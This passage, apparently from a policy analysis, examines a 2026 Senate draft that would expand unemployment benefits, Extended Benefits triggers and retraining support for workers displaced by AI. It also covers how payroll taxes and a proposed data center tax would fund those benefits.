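Section 101 of the U.S. Senate draft of 2026 would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and bar formulas that give some claimants fewer. Wyden proposed the same minimum in a narrower bill in September 2021 (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Bennet, Brown Introduce Bill to Provide Down Payment on Unemployment Insurance*, 2021), but it did not become law.

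Under this rule and the draft's 75% formula, some people could collect more in benefits than they earned in the base period. Twenty-six weeks of benefits would equal one and a half times the wages in the claimant's best quarter, unless the state's weekly cap reduced them. Someone whose only base-period wages were $9,000 from a single quarter could collect $13,500. Limits based on total wages exist partly to prevent this, and Congress could keep a looser version of them for people with very short work histories.

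### How Extended Benefits switch on today

Extended Benefits (EB) add 13 or 20 weeks for people who have used up their regular benefits, but only in states that meet one of several tests described by the Congressional Research Service.

A state pays up to 13 extra weeks of benefits if it passes the test that applies in every state. The test uses the insured unemployment rate, which is roughly the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming it. The rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

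In August 2025, 1.9 million people were claiming regular benefits, a little over 1% of covered workers. About four times as many would have to claim for the national rate to reach 5%. The rate can also fall because people run out of benefits, even if they are still looking for work, and this happens sooner in states with short limits.

States can adopt one or both of two easier tests. One requires an insured rate of 6%, with no comparison to earlier years. The other uses the ordinary unemployment rate, which includes people who receive no benefits. It provides 13 weeks when unemployment reaches 6.5% and 20 weeks when it reaches 8%, but only if the rate is at least 110% of its level in the same period of either of the previous two years.

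Workers with fewer weeks of regular benefits also get shorter extensions. Under the 13-week tests, the extension lasts 13 weeks or half as long as the regular benefit, whichever is less. A Florida worker with 12 weeks of regular benefits can therefore get only six more, for a total of 18, while a worker with 26 weeks can get a total of 39.

Claimants face stricter rules during the extra weeks. They must generally have worked the equivalent of 20 full-time weeks in the base period, and they can lose benefits for refusing any job they are able to do. A translator, for example, might have to accept warehouse work.

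### Why benefits stop in a long slump

The comparison with earlier years is meant to distinguish a recession from a state's usual level of unemployment, but it works badly when a recession lasts. Suppose unemployment in a state that uses the 110% test jumps from 4% to 9% and stays there. In the first two years, the state passes easily because at least one of the comparison years is still at 4%. In the third year, both comparison years are at 9%, so the benefits end because unemployment is below the required 9.9%, even though jobs are as scarce as before.

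Something similar happened after the Great Recession. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, but by late 2012 almost no state was still paying EB, even though national unemployment was close to 8%.

When a state no longer meets the test, it stops all EB payments at once, even to someone who has received only two of 13 weeks. No state has paid EB for any week of unemployment since 9 April 2022.

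### Extra weeks by act of Congress

In a recession, Congress usually creates a temporary programme of extra weeks rather than relying on Extended Benefits (EB). It created eight of these programmes between 1958 and 2008, and a ninth in March 2020. The ninth began with 13 weeks. Congress added 11 in December 2020 and another 29 in March 2021, for a total of 53, and the programme paid out $85.3 billion.

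Congress also paid the full cost of EB from March 2020 to September 2021, instead of the usual half. Thirteen states responded by adopting the test based on ordinary unemployment, but wrote their laws so that the test would expire when full federal funding ended. They seem to have objected to the easier test mainly because of its cost.

Extra weeks of benefits often came late. A Florida worker laid off at the start of April 2020 could get 12 weeks from the state, 13 federal weeks and at most six weeks of Extended Benefits (EB), which ran out by early November. Congress added more weeks in December, but they did not cover the gap, so the worker got no benefits for November and most of December unless they qualified for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA).

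The $600 supplement had already lapsed in July. The House had voted in May to extend it into January 2021, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Apart from President Trump's six-week substitute, there was no supplement for five months.

PUA and the extra weeks of federal benefits expired on 26 December 2020. Congress had passed an extension five days earlier, but Trump did not sign it until 27 December, and some states then needed weeks to reprogram their computers. The next extension became law on 11 March 2021, three days before the programmes were due to start closing. Long-term claimants had to plan without knowing whether their next payment would come.

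### The proposed triggers

The 2025 bill would replace most of this with fixed thresholds and make the federal government pay for EB in full. Under the U.S. Senate text, the number of extra weeks would depend on the average unemployment rate over three months, either in the state or nationally, whichever gave the state's workers more weeks.

| Average unemployment | Extended weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
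|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

None of these thresholds requires a comparison with earlier years, so benefits would continue in a long slump. The bill would also drop the comparison from the 5% test for the insured unemployment rate and count people on EB in that rate.

A separate trigger would respond to rising unemployment before it reached 5.5%. Every state would offer 13 extra weeks of benefits if the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest point in the preceding 12 months. The rule closely resembles a recession indicator that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start government payments automatically.

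If this trigger and one of the thresholds were both on, the text appears to add their weeks together. At 8.5% unemployment, that would give 65 extended weeks, or 91 weeks in total. The summary from Senator Bennet's office gives a maximum of 52 extended weeks and does not mention combining them.

The bill would also let claimants who have extended weeks left when a state's trigger turns off keep drawing them for up to six months. It would remove the special work-history rule for EB but keep the requirement to accept any job within a person's capabilities, which could matter a great deal to someone whose occupation is disappearing.

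These triggers would have worked well in 2020. By late June, once all states had published their figures for May, the three-month average was high enough, at over 10%, to trigger all 52 weeks. Most people laid off in March in states with 26 weeks of regular benefits would still have been receiving them. The extra weeks would not have lapsed in December, and average unemployment was still high enough to trigger at least 13 of them in September 2021, when Congress let its programmes expire. The triggers would not have prevented the $600 supplement from lapsing.

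### Whether "52 weeks" is the total

CBS News said the 2026 draft would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Blake gave the threshold as 8.5% and contrasted the 52 weeks with the current 26, as if 52 were the total.

The 52 weeks in the 2026 draft probably refers to extended weeks, not the total. In the 2025 bill, 8.5% unemployment brings 52 weeks of Extended Benefits on top of 26 weeks of regular benefits, for a total of 78. A worker would reach a total of 52 weeks at 6.5%. Sections 202 and 203 of the 2026 draft, on triggers and extra weeks, have the same headings as the matching sections of the 2025 bill, and both proposals pair 8.5% unemployment with 52 weeks. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026), the draft "builds on and expands" the earlier bill, so a cut from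 78 total weeks to 52 seems unlikely.

The total would still be below the record of 99 weeks, set after the Great Recession when temporary programmes and EB extended benefits in the states with the highest unemployment.

### A slow rise in unemployment

Both kinds of trigger suit a sudden recession, but job losses from AI could build up gradually as companies replace one team at a time or stop filling vacancies.

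Suppose unemployment starts at 4.3%, its level in August 2025, and rises steadily by 0.4 points a year. The current rate is then never more than 0.4 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The 0.5-point trigger never fires, however long the rise continues. That leaves the fixed thresholds:

| Years after the start | Unemployment | Extended weeks under the 2025 bill |
|---:|---:|---:|
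| 1 | 4.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 13 |
| 5.5 | 6.5% | 26 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 39 |
| 10.5 | 8.5% | 52 |

For three years, nobody would get an extra week of benefits because of national conditions, even though the number of unemployed people would grow by about two million. If the same climb to 5.5% took one year, the rise trigger would take effect after about five months, and workers would have 26 extended weeks by the end of the year. With the slower climb, they would have none after one year and only 13 when unemployment reached 5.5%.

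If unemployment rises slowly, the people laid off early would lose most. EB generally goes only to those whose one-year claim is still open when the extra weeks begin, and a claim opened in the first year would have expired by the third. The extra weeks of Jobseeker Allowance would also depend on high unemployment, so freelancers could face the same wait.

Present law would do even worse. States that use the ordinary unemployment rate to trigger EB would wait five and a half years for it to reach 6.5%. EB would then switch off once unemployment passed 8.8%, even though it was still rising, because a rise of 0.8 points over two years would be less than a 10% increase.

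Job losses confined to a few occupations might not raise the national unemployment rate enough to add weeks of benefits, however quickly they happen. The United States has fewer than 100,000 interpreters and translators. If all of them lost their jobs at once, the rate would rise by less than 0.06 percentage points. If half a million customer service representatives lost their jobs within a year and none found work, it would rise by about 0.3 points.

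The state thresholds would help if the losses were concentrated in one state, such as one with many call centers. But in a state with 3% unemployment, the rate would have to rise 2.5 points to reach 5.5%. Until then, a displaced translator or call center worker would get the regular 26 weeks, plus whatever the draft's separate program offered to those who retrain.

Congress could make the rise trigger more sensitive by comparing unemployment with its lowest level in the past 24 months instead of 12. In the slow example, the trigger would then fire after 15 months, at 4.8% unemployment. It still would not detect the loss of a small occupation. A separate trigger for each occupation would be difficult to run because monthly surveys reach too few people in most occupations to measure unemployment reliably, and officials would have to decide which occupation a worker belonged to.

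Longer regular benefits would avoid these problems because they would not depend on how many other people are unemployed. The Economic Policy Institute recommends longer benefits as part of a safety net for job loss from any cause. However, they would also give extra weeks in good economic times to people who could find work without them.

### The case for and against automatic triggers

The pandemic lapses are good evidence for automatic triggers. Nearly everyone in Congress agreed in 2020 that some help should continue, but families went without it while the parties argued over the amount or the president delayed his signature. An earlier programme of extra weeks also lapsed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2010, when national unemployment was above 9%.

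The cost would be hard to predict. The average weekly benefit was about $475 in the year to February 2026, so each million people on EB would cost about $25 billion a year. The draft's higher weekly benefits would increase that. Some of the cost would replace money that Congress would otherwise approve later, as it has in every major recession since the 1950s. But the payments would no longer need a new law to begin, so a future Congress that wanted to stop them would have to pass one.

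Automatic triggers can also extend benefits unnecessarily. Based on the figures published in August 2024, the 0.5-point trigger would have switched on with unemployment at just 4.3%, and no recession followed. All states would have offered 13 extra weeks of federally funded benefits in a fairly strong job market.

The 5.5% threshold has a similar weakness. California's unemployment rate was 5.5% in August 2025 and the District of Columbia's was 6%, while the national rate was 4.3%. With no comparison to earlier years, such places could offer EB for years outside a recession. Congress could fix this by requiring unemployment to be above its average over, say, the previous ten years. EB could then still continue through a slump of three or four years, which the present two-year comparison does not allow.

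Critics also worry that people will search longer if benefits last longer. Pandemic evidence on larger payments suggests a modest effect, and the effect should matter least when jobs are scarce. The concern is stronger for a trigger that can extend benefits when unemployment is under 5%. It is also stronger for people waiting for a vacancy in an occupation that AI is shrinking, because each month of that search delays their move to another line of work. Extra weeks would be more useful to these workers if they also got help changing occupation.

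## How benefits are paid for

Employers in each state pay for almost all regular benefits through a state payroll tax. A much smaller federal payroll tax covers the cost of running the system, half of Extended Benefits (EB) and loans to states whose money has run out. Wyden's draft would increase regular benefits and make them last longer, but its contents page lists no change to either tax.

### Two payroll taxes

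States charge an employer more if its former employees have drawn more in benefits, which is called experience rating. In many states the agency keeps a running account for each employer. Suppose a company has paid $200,000 in tax and its former staff have drawn $150,000. If it then lays off 20 people who draw $5,000 each, its account goes from $50,000 in credit to $50,000 in deficit, and its tax rate goes up.

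The tax rate is capped, so a company that lays off most of its staff repays only a fraction of the cost. California's top rate is 6.2% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $434. If a call center there replaces 400 of its 500 employees with software, and each of them draws $375 a week for 14 weeks, the benefits total $2.1 million. The top rate on the remaining 100 jobs raises $43,400 a year. The company would need about 48 years to cover the cost, and other employers make up the difference in the meantime.

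The $7,000 in that calculation is the taxable wage base, the part of each worker's annual pay that the tax applies to. It is the lowest base federal law allows states to use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal tax has had the same base since 1983, while prices have more than tripled. Some states have much higher bases, such as Washington State, where it is above $70,000.

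A low taxable wage base makes the tax a larger share of pay for low-paid jobs. At a 3% rate, an employer in a state that taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages pays $210 a year for a clerk earning $31,200 and the same $210 for an analyst earning $104,000, although the analyst can usually draw a larger benefit.

The federal tax of $42 a worker raises roughly $6 billion a year. Part of the money goes to the public employment offices that match jobseekers with vacancies.

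### How much a trust fund should hold

In a recession, claims jump while payrolls shrink, so a state has to save beforehand or borrow. The Labor Department judges a state's savings by the "average high cost multiple", which compares them with the cost of past recessions.

The department first divides the fund's balance by total wages in covered jobs over the past year. It then averages benefits as a share of wages for the three years when that share was highest, looking back 20 years or over the last three recessions, whichever is longer. The multiple is the first figure divided by the second. A fund at 1.0, the recommended minimum, could pay benefits at that average rate for a year without any new tax income.

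California began 2020 with about $3.3 billion in its unemployment trust fund, or roughly 0.3% of covered wages. Benefits in its three worst years had averaged about 1.5% of wages, so its multiple was around 0.2, enough to pay benefits at that rate for about ten weeks. The state started borrowing at the end of April.

Just before the pandemic, 31 states met the minimum of 1.0 and 22 of the 53 programmes fell short, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal law does not require states to meet the minimum, but those that fall short can lose access to interest-free short-term loans. States that meet it may still have to borrow, as Hawaii did when tourism stopped.

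### Which states repaid their loans

In September 2019 only the U.S. Virgin Islands owed the federal government money for unemployment benefits, a total of $64 million. Two years later, 12 jurisdictions owed $45.6 billion. Seven of the 19 that had been in debt in September 2020 had repaid, but the others had borrowed more.

The Treasury let states use federal pandemic relief money to repay the loans and refill their funds. Texas used about $7 billion, Illinois $2.7 billion and Ohio about $1.5 billion. Their employers avoided a tax increase, but the policy also rewarded states for having saved too little, because it gave them federal money to cover shortfalls that other states had avoided by saving at their own employers' expense.

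New York did not pay off its debt until 2025, when it used about $7 billion of state money to do so and raised its maximum weekly benefit from $504 to $869. California still owes $18.7 billion, more than 40% of what all borrowers together owed in September 2021.

### How California's debt raises employers' federal tax

If a state has an unpaid loan on 1 January two years in a row and does not clear it by 10 November of the second year, its employers lose 0.3 percentage points of their FUTA credit. They lose another 0.3 points each year until the state repays. For California's employers the schedule has worked like this:

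| Year | Federal tax rate | Tax per worker |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 0.6% | $42 |
| 2022 | 0.9% | $63 |
| 2023 | 1.2% | $84 |
| 2024 | 1.5% | $105 |
| 2025 | 1.8% | $126 |
| 2026 | 2.1% | $147 |

A restaurant with 50 employees therefore owes $5,250 more for 2026 than it would in a state without a loan, even if it has never laid anyone off. Long-standing debts can bring a further surcharge, which the table does not include.

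The extra tax goes towards repaying the loan. If it applies to 15 million jobs, it will raise roughly $1.6 billion for 2026. But in December 2024 California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, expected benefits to exceed state tax receipts by about $2 billion a year for the next several years. New borrowing could therefore cancel out the repayments. The state also owes interest, which federal law bars it from paying out of its unemployment fund.

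The office recommended raising California's wage base from $7,000 to $46,800, the annual pay at which a worker reaches the current maximum benefit of $450 a week. Two bills in the U.S. House, H.R. 1959 and H.R. 8892, would instead exempt some small businesses from the federal tax increase. The exemption would help those businesses but slow repayment of the loan.

### Who would pay for the 2026 draft

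Senator Bennet's summary (2025) distinguishes new requirements for state programmes from new permanent federal programmes. Who pays under the 2026 draft depends on the same distinction. The table uses the 2025 bill's terms for the emergency supplement and the Jobseeker Allowance, which both reappear in the 2026 draft.

| Benefit | Who pays now | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benefits, including the 26-week minimum, the 75% formula and wider eligibility | State funds | State funds |
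| Extended Benefits | State funds and the federal government, half each | Federal government |
| The increase to 100% of wages in an emergency | No such benefit | Federal government |
| Jobseeker Allowance | No such benefit | Federal government |
| Transition Wages | No such benefit | Federal government |

The regular benefits would be expensive for states, which paid out about $38 billion in fiscal year 2025. Raising the typical benefit from half of wages to 75%, with higher caps, would increase that by about half, or $19 billion a year, which is about $125 per covered worker. The full increase would be larger because this estimate excludes the cost of longer benefits in states such as Florida and of covering more people.

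California would have particular trouble paying for a 50% rise in benefits. It pays about $7 billion a year now, so the rise would add about $3.5 billion to the annual costs of a fund that is already short of money, and the state already uses its highest schedule of tax rates. Unless the legislature raised the wage base, the state would have to borrow most of the money. Its employers would then lose more of their federal tax credit, even though the state's law met every federal standard.

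The federal share would also exceed the payroll tax revenue that usually funds it. EB alone could cost about $25 billion a year for each million recipients, around four times what the federal payroll tax raises. Congress would have to pay the rest from general taxes or borrowing.

Wyden's 2026 plan leaves out the higher federal wage base he proposed in 2021. This avoids a fight with employers over an open tax increase, but it leaves each state legislature to raise the tax that pays for benefits set by the federal government.

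### The data center tax

Wyden's separate draft would tax companies that operate data centers in the United States. The August white paper, Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), proposes a "low single-digit rate" on gross receipts, meaning everything a data center earns from sales before subtracting costs. If the rate were 3%, an operator with $1 billion in receipts would owe $30 million whether it made a profit or a loss.

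The white paper aims the tax at the building boom that accelerated at the end of 2023. For all but the largest companies, equipment and buildings from before 2024 would reduce the tax. The operator would owe $24 million instead of $30 million if these made up a fifth of its assets. The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, small local data centers that do not serve the biggest cloud companies, and small in-house computer departments at businesses that do not sell AI or cloud services.

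A company that runs its AI service in its own data center does not bill itself for using the center, so a simple tax on receipts would miss that use. For the largest companies, the white paper proposes estimating receipts by adding a profit margin to costs such as rent, wages, electricity and part of the price of the equipment. These companies would pay tax on the estimate or their actual receipts, whichever was higher. If a company's costs came to $4 billion and Congress set the margin at 15%, it would owe tax on at least $4.6 billion. At a 3% rate, the tax would be at least $138 million.

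The estimate would apply to companies with, for example, more than $25 billion in data center assets. It would also apply to a data center that provides more than half its services to one very large customer, such as a company that spends $2 billion a year on them. Otherwise a technology company could avoid the rule by having someone else own the building.

According to the Senate Finance Committee, the October draft would also withdraw these tax breaks from data centers:

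- bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it
- Opportunity Zone benefits, which reward investment in designated low-income areas
- research and development tax credits

Withdrawing bonus depreciation would mostly change when companies pay tax. A company that buys $1 billion of servers can now deduct all of it in the first year and save $210 million at the 21% corporate tax rate. Under the ordinary schedule, it would deduct $200 million in the first year, saving $42 million, and deduct the rest over the next five years. The Treasury would collect $168 million more in the first year and that much less over the next five. Losing a research credit, by contrast, would permanently raise a company's tax.

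### Whether the tax would pay for the benefits

Neither the white paper nor the October announcement estimates how much the tax would raise, and the announcement does not estimate how much the benefits would cost. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports the tax, asked Wyden to get a revenue estimate from the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress.

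A rough comparison suggests that the tax would fall well short of paying for the whole package. The Jobseeker Allowance alone could cost $36 billion a year, which would require $1.2 trillion in taxable receipts at a 3% rate. The white paper puts this year's spending on data centers by the largest cloud companies at about $700 billion, but that figure measures investment, not receipts. The tax could still pay for a smaller program, and its revenue would grow with the industry.

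The tax is also only loosely tied to the benefits. In August the committee's Democratic staff were still asking for comments on how to use the revenue, and said only that Wyden wanted direct aid for people harmed by AI to be a priority. The contents page of the benefits draft lists no fund to receive the money.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a closer connection between taxes and spending in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). His bill would create a dedicated federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, which would make it harder for Congress to spend the money on something else. But if benefits could come only from such a fund, the money might run short in a year when many people needed it. It would be safer to put the tax in a dedicated fund and let the Treasury cover any shortfall.

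Another proposal, described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), is an excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Its rates would rise with unemployment, so it would raise the most money when job losses were highest, whatever their cause. The money would fund work such as building homes and caring for children and older people.

### Objections to the data center tax

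A tax on receipts can take a large share of profit from a business with a small margin. If a data center keeps $10 of every $100 it receives, a 3% tax takes $3, or 30% of the profit, before any other tax. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calculated that at such a margin total taxes would exceed 100% of profits in four of the 12 jurisdictions it examined. A 1% tax would take only 10% of the same profit. The largest cloud companies usually have wider margins, so the tax would be a greater danger to smaller operators that borrowed heavily to build new sites. Congress could protect them with a lower rate or a larger exemption.

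The Tax Foundation, which generally opposes taxes on gross receipts, points out that these taxes can pile up as one business sells to another. Wyden's version should pile up less than a tax on all companies, because only data center operators would owe it. But a bank that rents computing power could still pay a higher price and pass the increase on to its customers.

Critics quoted in *Top Senate Dem’s new tax idea gets torched* (Schmad, 2026) call the proposal a national internet tax that would reach nearly every American. Customers would probably pay part of the tax, but the amounts should be small. If half of a $20 monthly subscription paid for data center services, a 3% tax passed on in full would add 30 cents a month.

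The objection that the tax falls on the wrong companies is harder to answer. A data center that streams films would owe it, while an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay only through higher prices for computing. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that lawmakers have started choosing a tax before deciding its purpose. If the purpose is to make companies pay for layoffs, experience rating already does this, and a higher wage base would strengthen it. If the purpose is to raise money from the growth of AI, a data center tax makes more sense.

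In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) warns that job losses from AI would shrink the existing tax base. Unemployment insurance is especially exposed because it is funded by payroll taxes. The alternatives Ramzanali lists include a tax on windfall profits, which would spare companies with thin margins, and a "robot tax" on employers that automate. To collect a robot tax, officials would have to distinguish software that replaced workers from software that only helped them.

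### The argument over state control

Under the benefits draft, state legislatures would lose much of their power to choose low taxes and modest benefits. Florida's maximum weekly benefit would roughly triple, and the state would have to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks instead of 12. Its legislators could reasonably object that Congress was setting the benefits while making Florida's employers pay for them.

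Supporters can reply that the cap would be tied to each state's own average wage, so Mississippi would not have to match Massachusetts's benefits. They can also make the old argument that without common standards, a state that raises payroll taxes to pay better benefits risks losing employers to a neighbour with lower taxes. That risk is one reason Congress created the federal tax and credit in 1935. When state benefits prove too small in a recession, taxpayers in every state pay for the federal emergency supplements.

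These replies justify a minimum, but not necessarily one as high as 75% of wages. To address the complaint about cost, Congress could pay part of the increase for the first few years or set a lower minimum that states could exceed.

States could refuse to comply, but their employers would then risk losing $378 per worker in FUTA credit, compared with an average cost of about $125 per worker for the higher weekly benefits. A state might argue in court that this is coercion. The Supreme Court rejected that argument about the original tax by five votes to four in *Steward Machine Company v. Davis* (1937), but in 2012 it found a law unconstitutionally coercive because it threatened states with the loss of all their federal Medicaid money. A challenge over the FUTA credit would probably be harder to win, because the credit involves much smaller sums and goes to employers, not to state budgets.

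Fiscal conservatives are also concerned that states would make decisions that the federal government pays for. If the federal government pays for all of EB, a state saves nothing by helping long-term claimants find work sooner. The Jobseeker Allowance could also give states a reason to reject claims. If a state approves the warehouse clerk's claim under the new formula, its fund pays $450 a week, but if it decides that the clerk committed misconduct, its fund pays nothing and the federal government may pay $250. Congress could reduce this incentive by auditing denials and charging states for any allowance paid to people they wrongly rejected.

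## Income support for workers who retrain

Unemployment insurance works best for people who can expect to find a job like the one they lost. If a call center agent's employer and its competitors all switch to software, the agent could follow every rule and still have no job offers when the payments stop. The agent may need to train for another occupation, and many courses last longer than 26 weeks.

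States cannot deny people benefits for attending training that the state agency has approved, but most states do not provide extra weeks of benefits for it. In 2009, Congress offered states money for reforms, including an additional 26 weeks of benefits for people in approved training. More than a dozen states adopted the extra weeks.

### Earnings after a permanent layoff

Displaced workers, whose jobs are permanently gone, often earn less even after they find new work. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) tracked Pennsylvanians who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left during a mass layoff. About five years later, they were still earning roughly 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs.

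At a 25% loss, the warehouse clerk on $600 a week would lose $7,800 a year. The full 26 weeks of benefits under Wyden's formula would total $11,700, enough to cover only about a year and a half of that loss, and the clerk would have spent the money on living costs long before then.

Later studies have found losses of different sizes, partly because losses depend so much on the state of the economy. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that men laid off after at least three years at a larger company lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay over the next two decades if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%. These studies cover people with several years at one employer, and recent hires usually have less to lose.

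Stettner (2021) told a House committee in *Andrew Stettner Written Testimony* that about a third of the three million Americans displaced between 2015 and 2017 were out of work when the government surveyed them in early 2018. National unemployment was only about 4% at the time.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation's skill requirements were changing. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paying occupations where their old skills were still useful. If that is right, retraining could in principle prevent part of the loss.

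### What Transition Wages would pay

The Senate Finance Committee describes Transition Wages, in section 301 of the U.S. Senate draft, as support for workers "displaced by AI disruption" while they pursue education and retraining for higher-paying jobs. Claimants would therefore seem to need to have lost a job because of technology and be enrolled in a course. The committee's announcement does not give a weekly amount or a rule for proving that technology caused the job loss.

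Press accounts conflict on how long the support would last. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites Roll Call's figure of up to two years. Both could be right if Roll Call's figure covers all benefits combined. In a state with very high unemployment, 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 weeks of Extended Benefits and 26 weeks of Transition Wages would add up to 104 weeks. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Roll Call may have meant two years of Transition Wages alone.

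The difference matters most when unemployment is low and nobody gets Extended Benefits. Under the shorter reading, the clerk would then have 52 weeks of support in total. That is enough for a nine-month certificate if the clerk enrolls within three months of the layoff, but not for a two-year nursing degree. If the programme paid the average unemployment benefit of about $475 a week, supporting 100,000 trainees would cost $1.2 billion for 26 weeks each and $4.9 billion for 104.

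Section 302 adds a pilot scholarship programme, which Blake describes as tuition assistance for workers in job training. Because it is a pilot, some people who qualify for Transition Wages may get no scholarship and have to pay their fees another way. Federal Pell Grants, which go to students with low incomes, could cover some of those fees. Since July 2026 they have also been available for some courses as short as eight weeks.

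### The precedent of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress has tied aid to the cause of a job loss before. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which dates from 1962, helped people who lost work to foreign competition. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), such programmes are meant to address the harm from economic changes that policymakers otherwise consider beneficial. Consumers gained from cheaper imports while a smaller number of workers lost their jobs, so the government compensated those workers.

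Before workers could get TAA, a group of them, their union, their employer or a state job center had to file a petition with the Labor Department and the state's governor. Under the Trade Act, the department then had to announce an investigation in the Federal Register, and anyone with a substantial interest had ten days to request a public hearing. Investigators collected sales and production figures from the employer and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports.

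Trade had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, but it did not have to be the main cause. If the department agreed, it certified the whole group, and each worker then applied to the state for benefits. People who stayed in approved training could get weekly payments for up to 130 weeks, including their regular unemployment benefits. TAA also paid for the training and offered up to $1,250 toward moving for a new job.

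The weekly payment was the same as the worker's unemployment benefit, so it was just as low in states such as Florida. Stettner noted that other programmes had replaced more of workers' wages, including one for loggers who lost work when the federal government enlarged Redwood National Park.

The rules could also treat workers in nearly identical situations differently. In the version of the law in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 93–618* (1975), workers whose factory moved abroad could qualify if the new country had a free trade agreement with the United States or belonged to certain trade programmes. Otherwise, they needed evidence that competing imports had risen or were likely to rise. Workers whose factory moved to China therefore needed this evidence, while those whose factory moved to Mexico could qualify without it.

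TAA covered only a small part of the damage from trade. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared areas with different exposure to Chinese imports. Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker raised government payments by about $58 per adult, of which TAA accounted for only 23 cents and disability benefits for over $8. Many workers never had a petition filed for them, and others did not enroll after the Labor Department approved one.

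The programme began to shut down in July 2021, when it went back to older rules that excluded most service workers. Since 1 July 2022 the department has been unable to certify new groups, although people it had already certified could keep their benefits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from March, would update the programme and extend it to employees of public agencies. It has sections on training, wage insurance and help with child care. Neither version would help a call center worker replaced by software unless trade had also contributed to the job loss.

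### Proving that AI cost someone a job

AI often leaves much less evidence of its role in job losses than foreign competition, which can be traced through customs records or a new factory overseas. If a company buys an AI system for customer service, loses a large client and cuts 100 jobs in the same quarter, the software license shows the purchase but not how many of the 100 workers would have kept their jobs without the AI.

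Employers may also have reasons to misreport why they laid people off. A company worried about its reputation could deny that AI was involved. Another could blame AI for layoffs that were ordinary cost-cutting, because this sounds better to investors or because it would get former staff more federal money at no cost to the company. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI as an open question.

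Employees, like freelancers, can lose work for reasons that only the client knows. If a translation agency closes because its clients now use software, its translators have lost their jobs to AI that their employer never used. The Trade Act addressed a similar problem in TAA by letting some employees of companies that supplied factories hurt by imports qualify as "secondary workers". Congress could write the same rule for AI, but investigators would then have to examine two companies for each claim.

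A New York State Senate bill would address a small part of the evidence problem. It would top up the pay of people who take a new job after losing one to automation or AI. The state could not deny a claim solely because the employer refused to document its use of the technology, but the worker would still need some other evidence.

Judging workers by their job prospects would be simpler than finding out why their employer cut the job. Federal job-training law already has a category for "dislocated workers", which includes people who have been laid off and are unlikely to return to their previous occupation or industry. Officials can judge this from vacancies and the worker's skills. A travel agent would qualify whether the cause was AI, a website or a change in tastes. This test would cost more because more people would qualify, but it would avoid months of investigation while people run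 out of money.

### Whether retraining raises earnings

The two best-known studies of TAA had very different results. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in an evaluation led by the research firm Mathematica, compared participants with similar unemployment benefit claimants who were not eligible for TAA. Participants earned much less at first, as expected while they were in class, but they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group in the fourth year. The evaluators estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

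In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used earnings records for about 300,000 people to compare similar workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict Labor Department investigators. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and which one a group got was largely a matter of chance. Workers with approved petitions gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total.

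Hyman's result is probably closer to TAA's true effect. Mathematica's evaluators could match people on age, past wages and other recorded traits, but TAA participants may have come from industries in worse decline, which would make the programme look harmful. Many participants also finished training during the Great Recession. Still, the yearly gain Hyman found had disappeared by the tenth year, and it applies to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator could decide whether a petition was approved.

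Reviews of other programmes also suggest that training takes time to work. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes from around the world. The average effect was close to zero in the short run. It became more positive two or three years after people finished, especially for programmes that taught skills, so an evaluation that stops after a year would miss most of the benefit.

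The strongest results come from training for a particular industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. The programmes screened applicants and helped participants with problems outside the classroom. They may do less for people who would fail the screening, and a programme for hundreds of thousands of people could hardly be so selective.

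AI could automate the jobs that workers retrain for, a risk that these studies could not measure. A displaced customer service agent might spend a year training as a bookkeeper and graduate as companies start automating bookkeeping. Shorter courses would reduce how much workers lose if this happens, and agencies could favour courses with an employer committed to hiring the graduates.

### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

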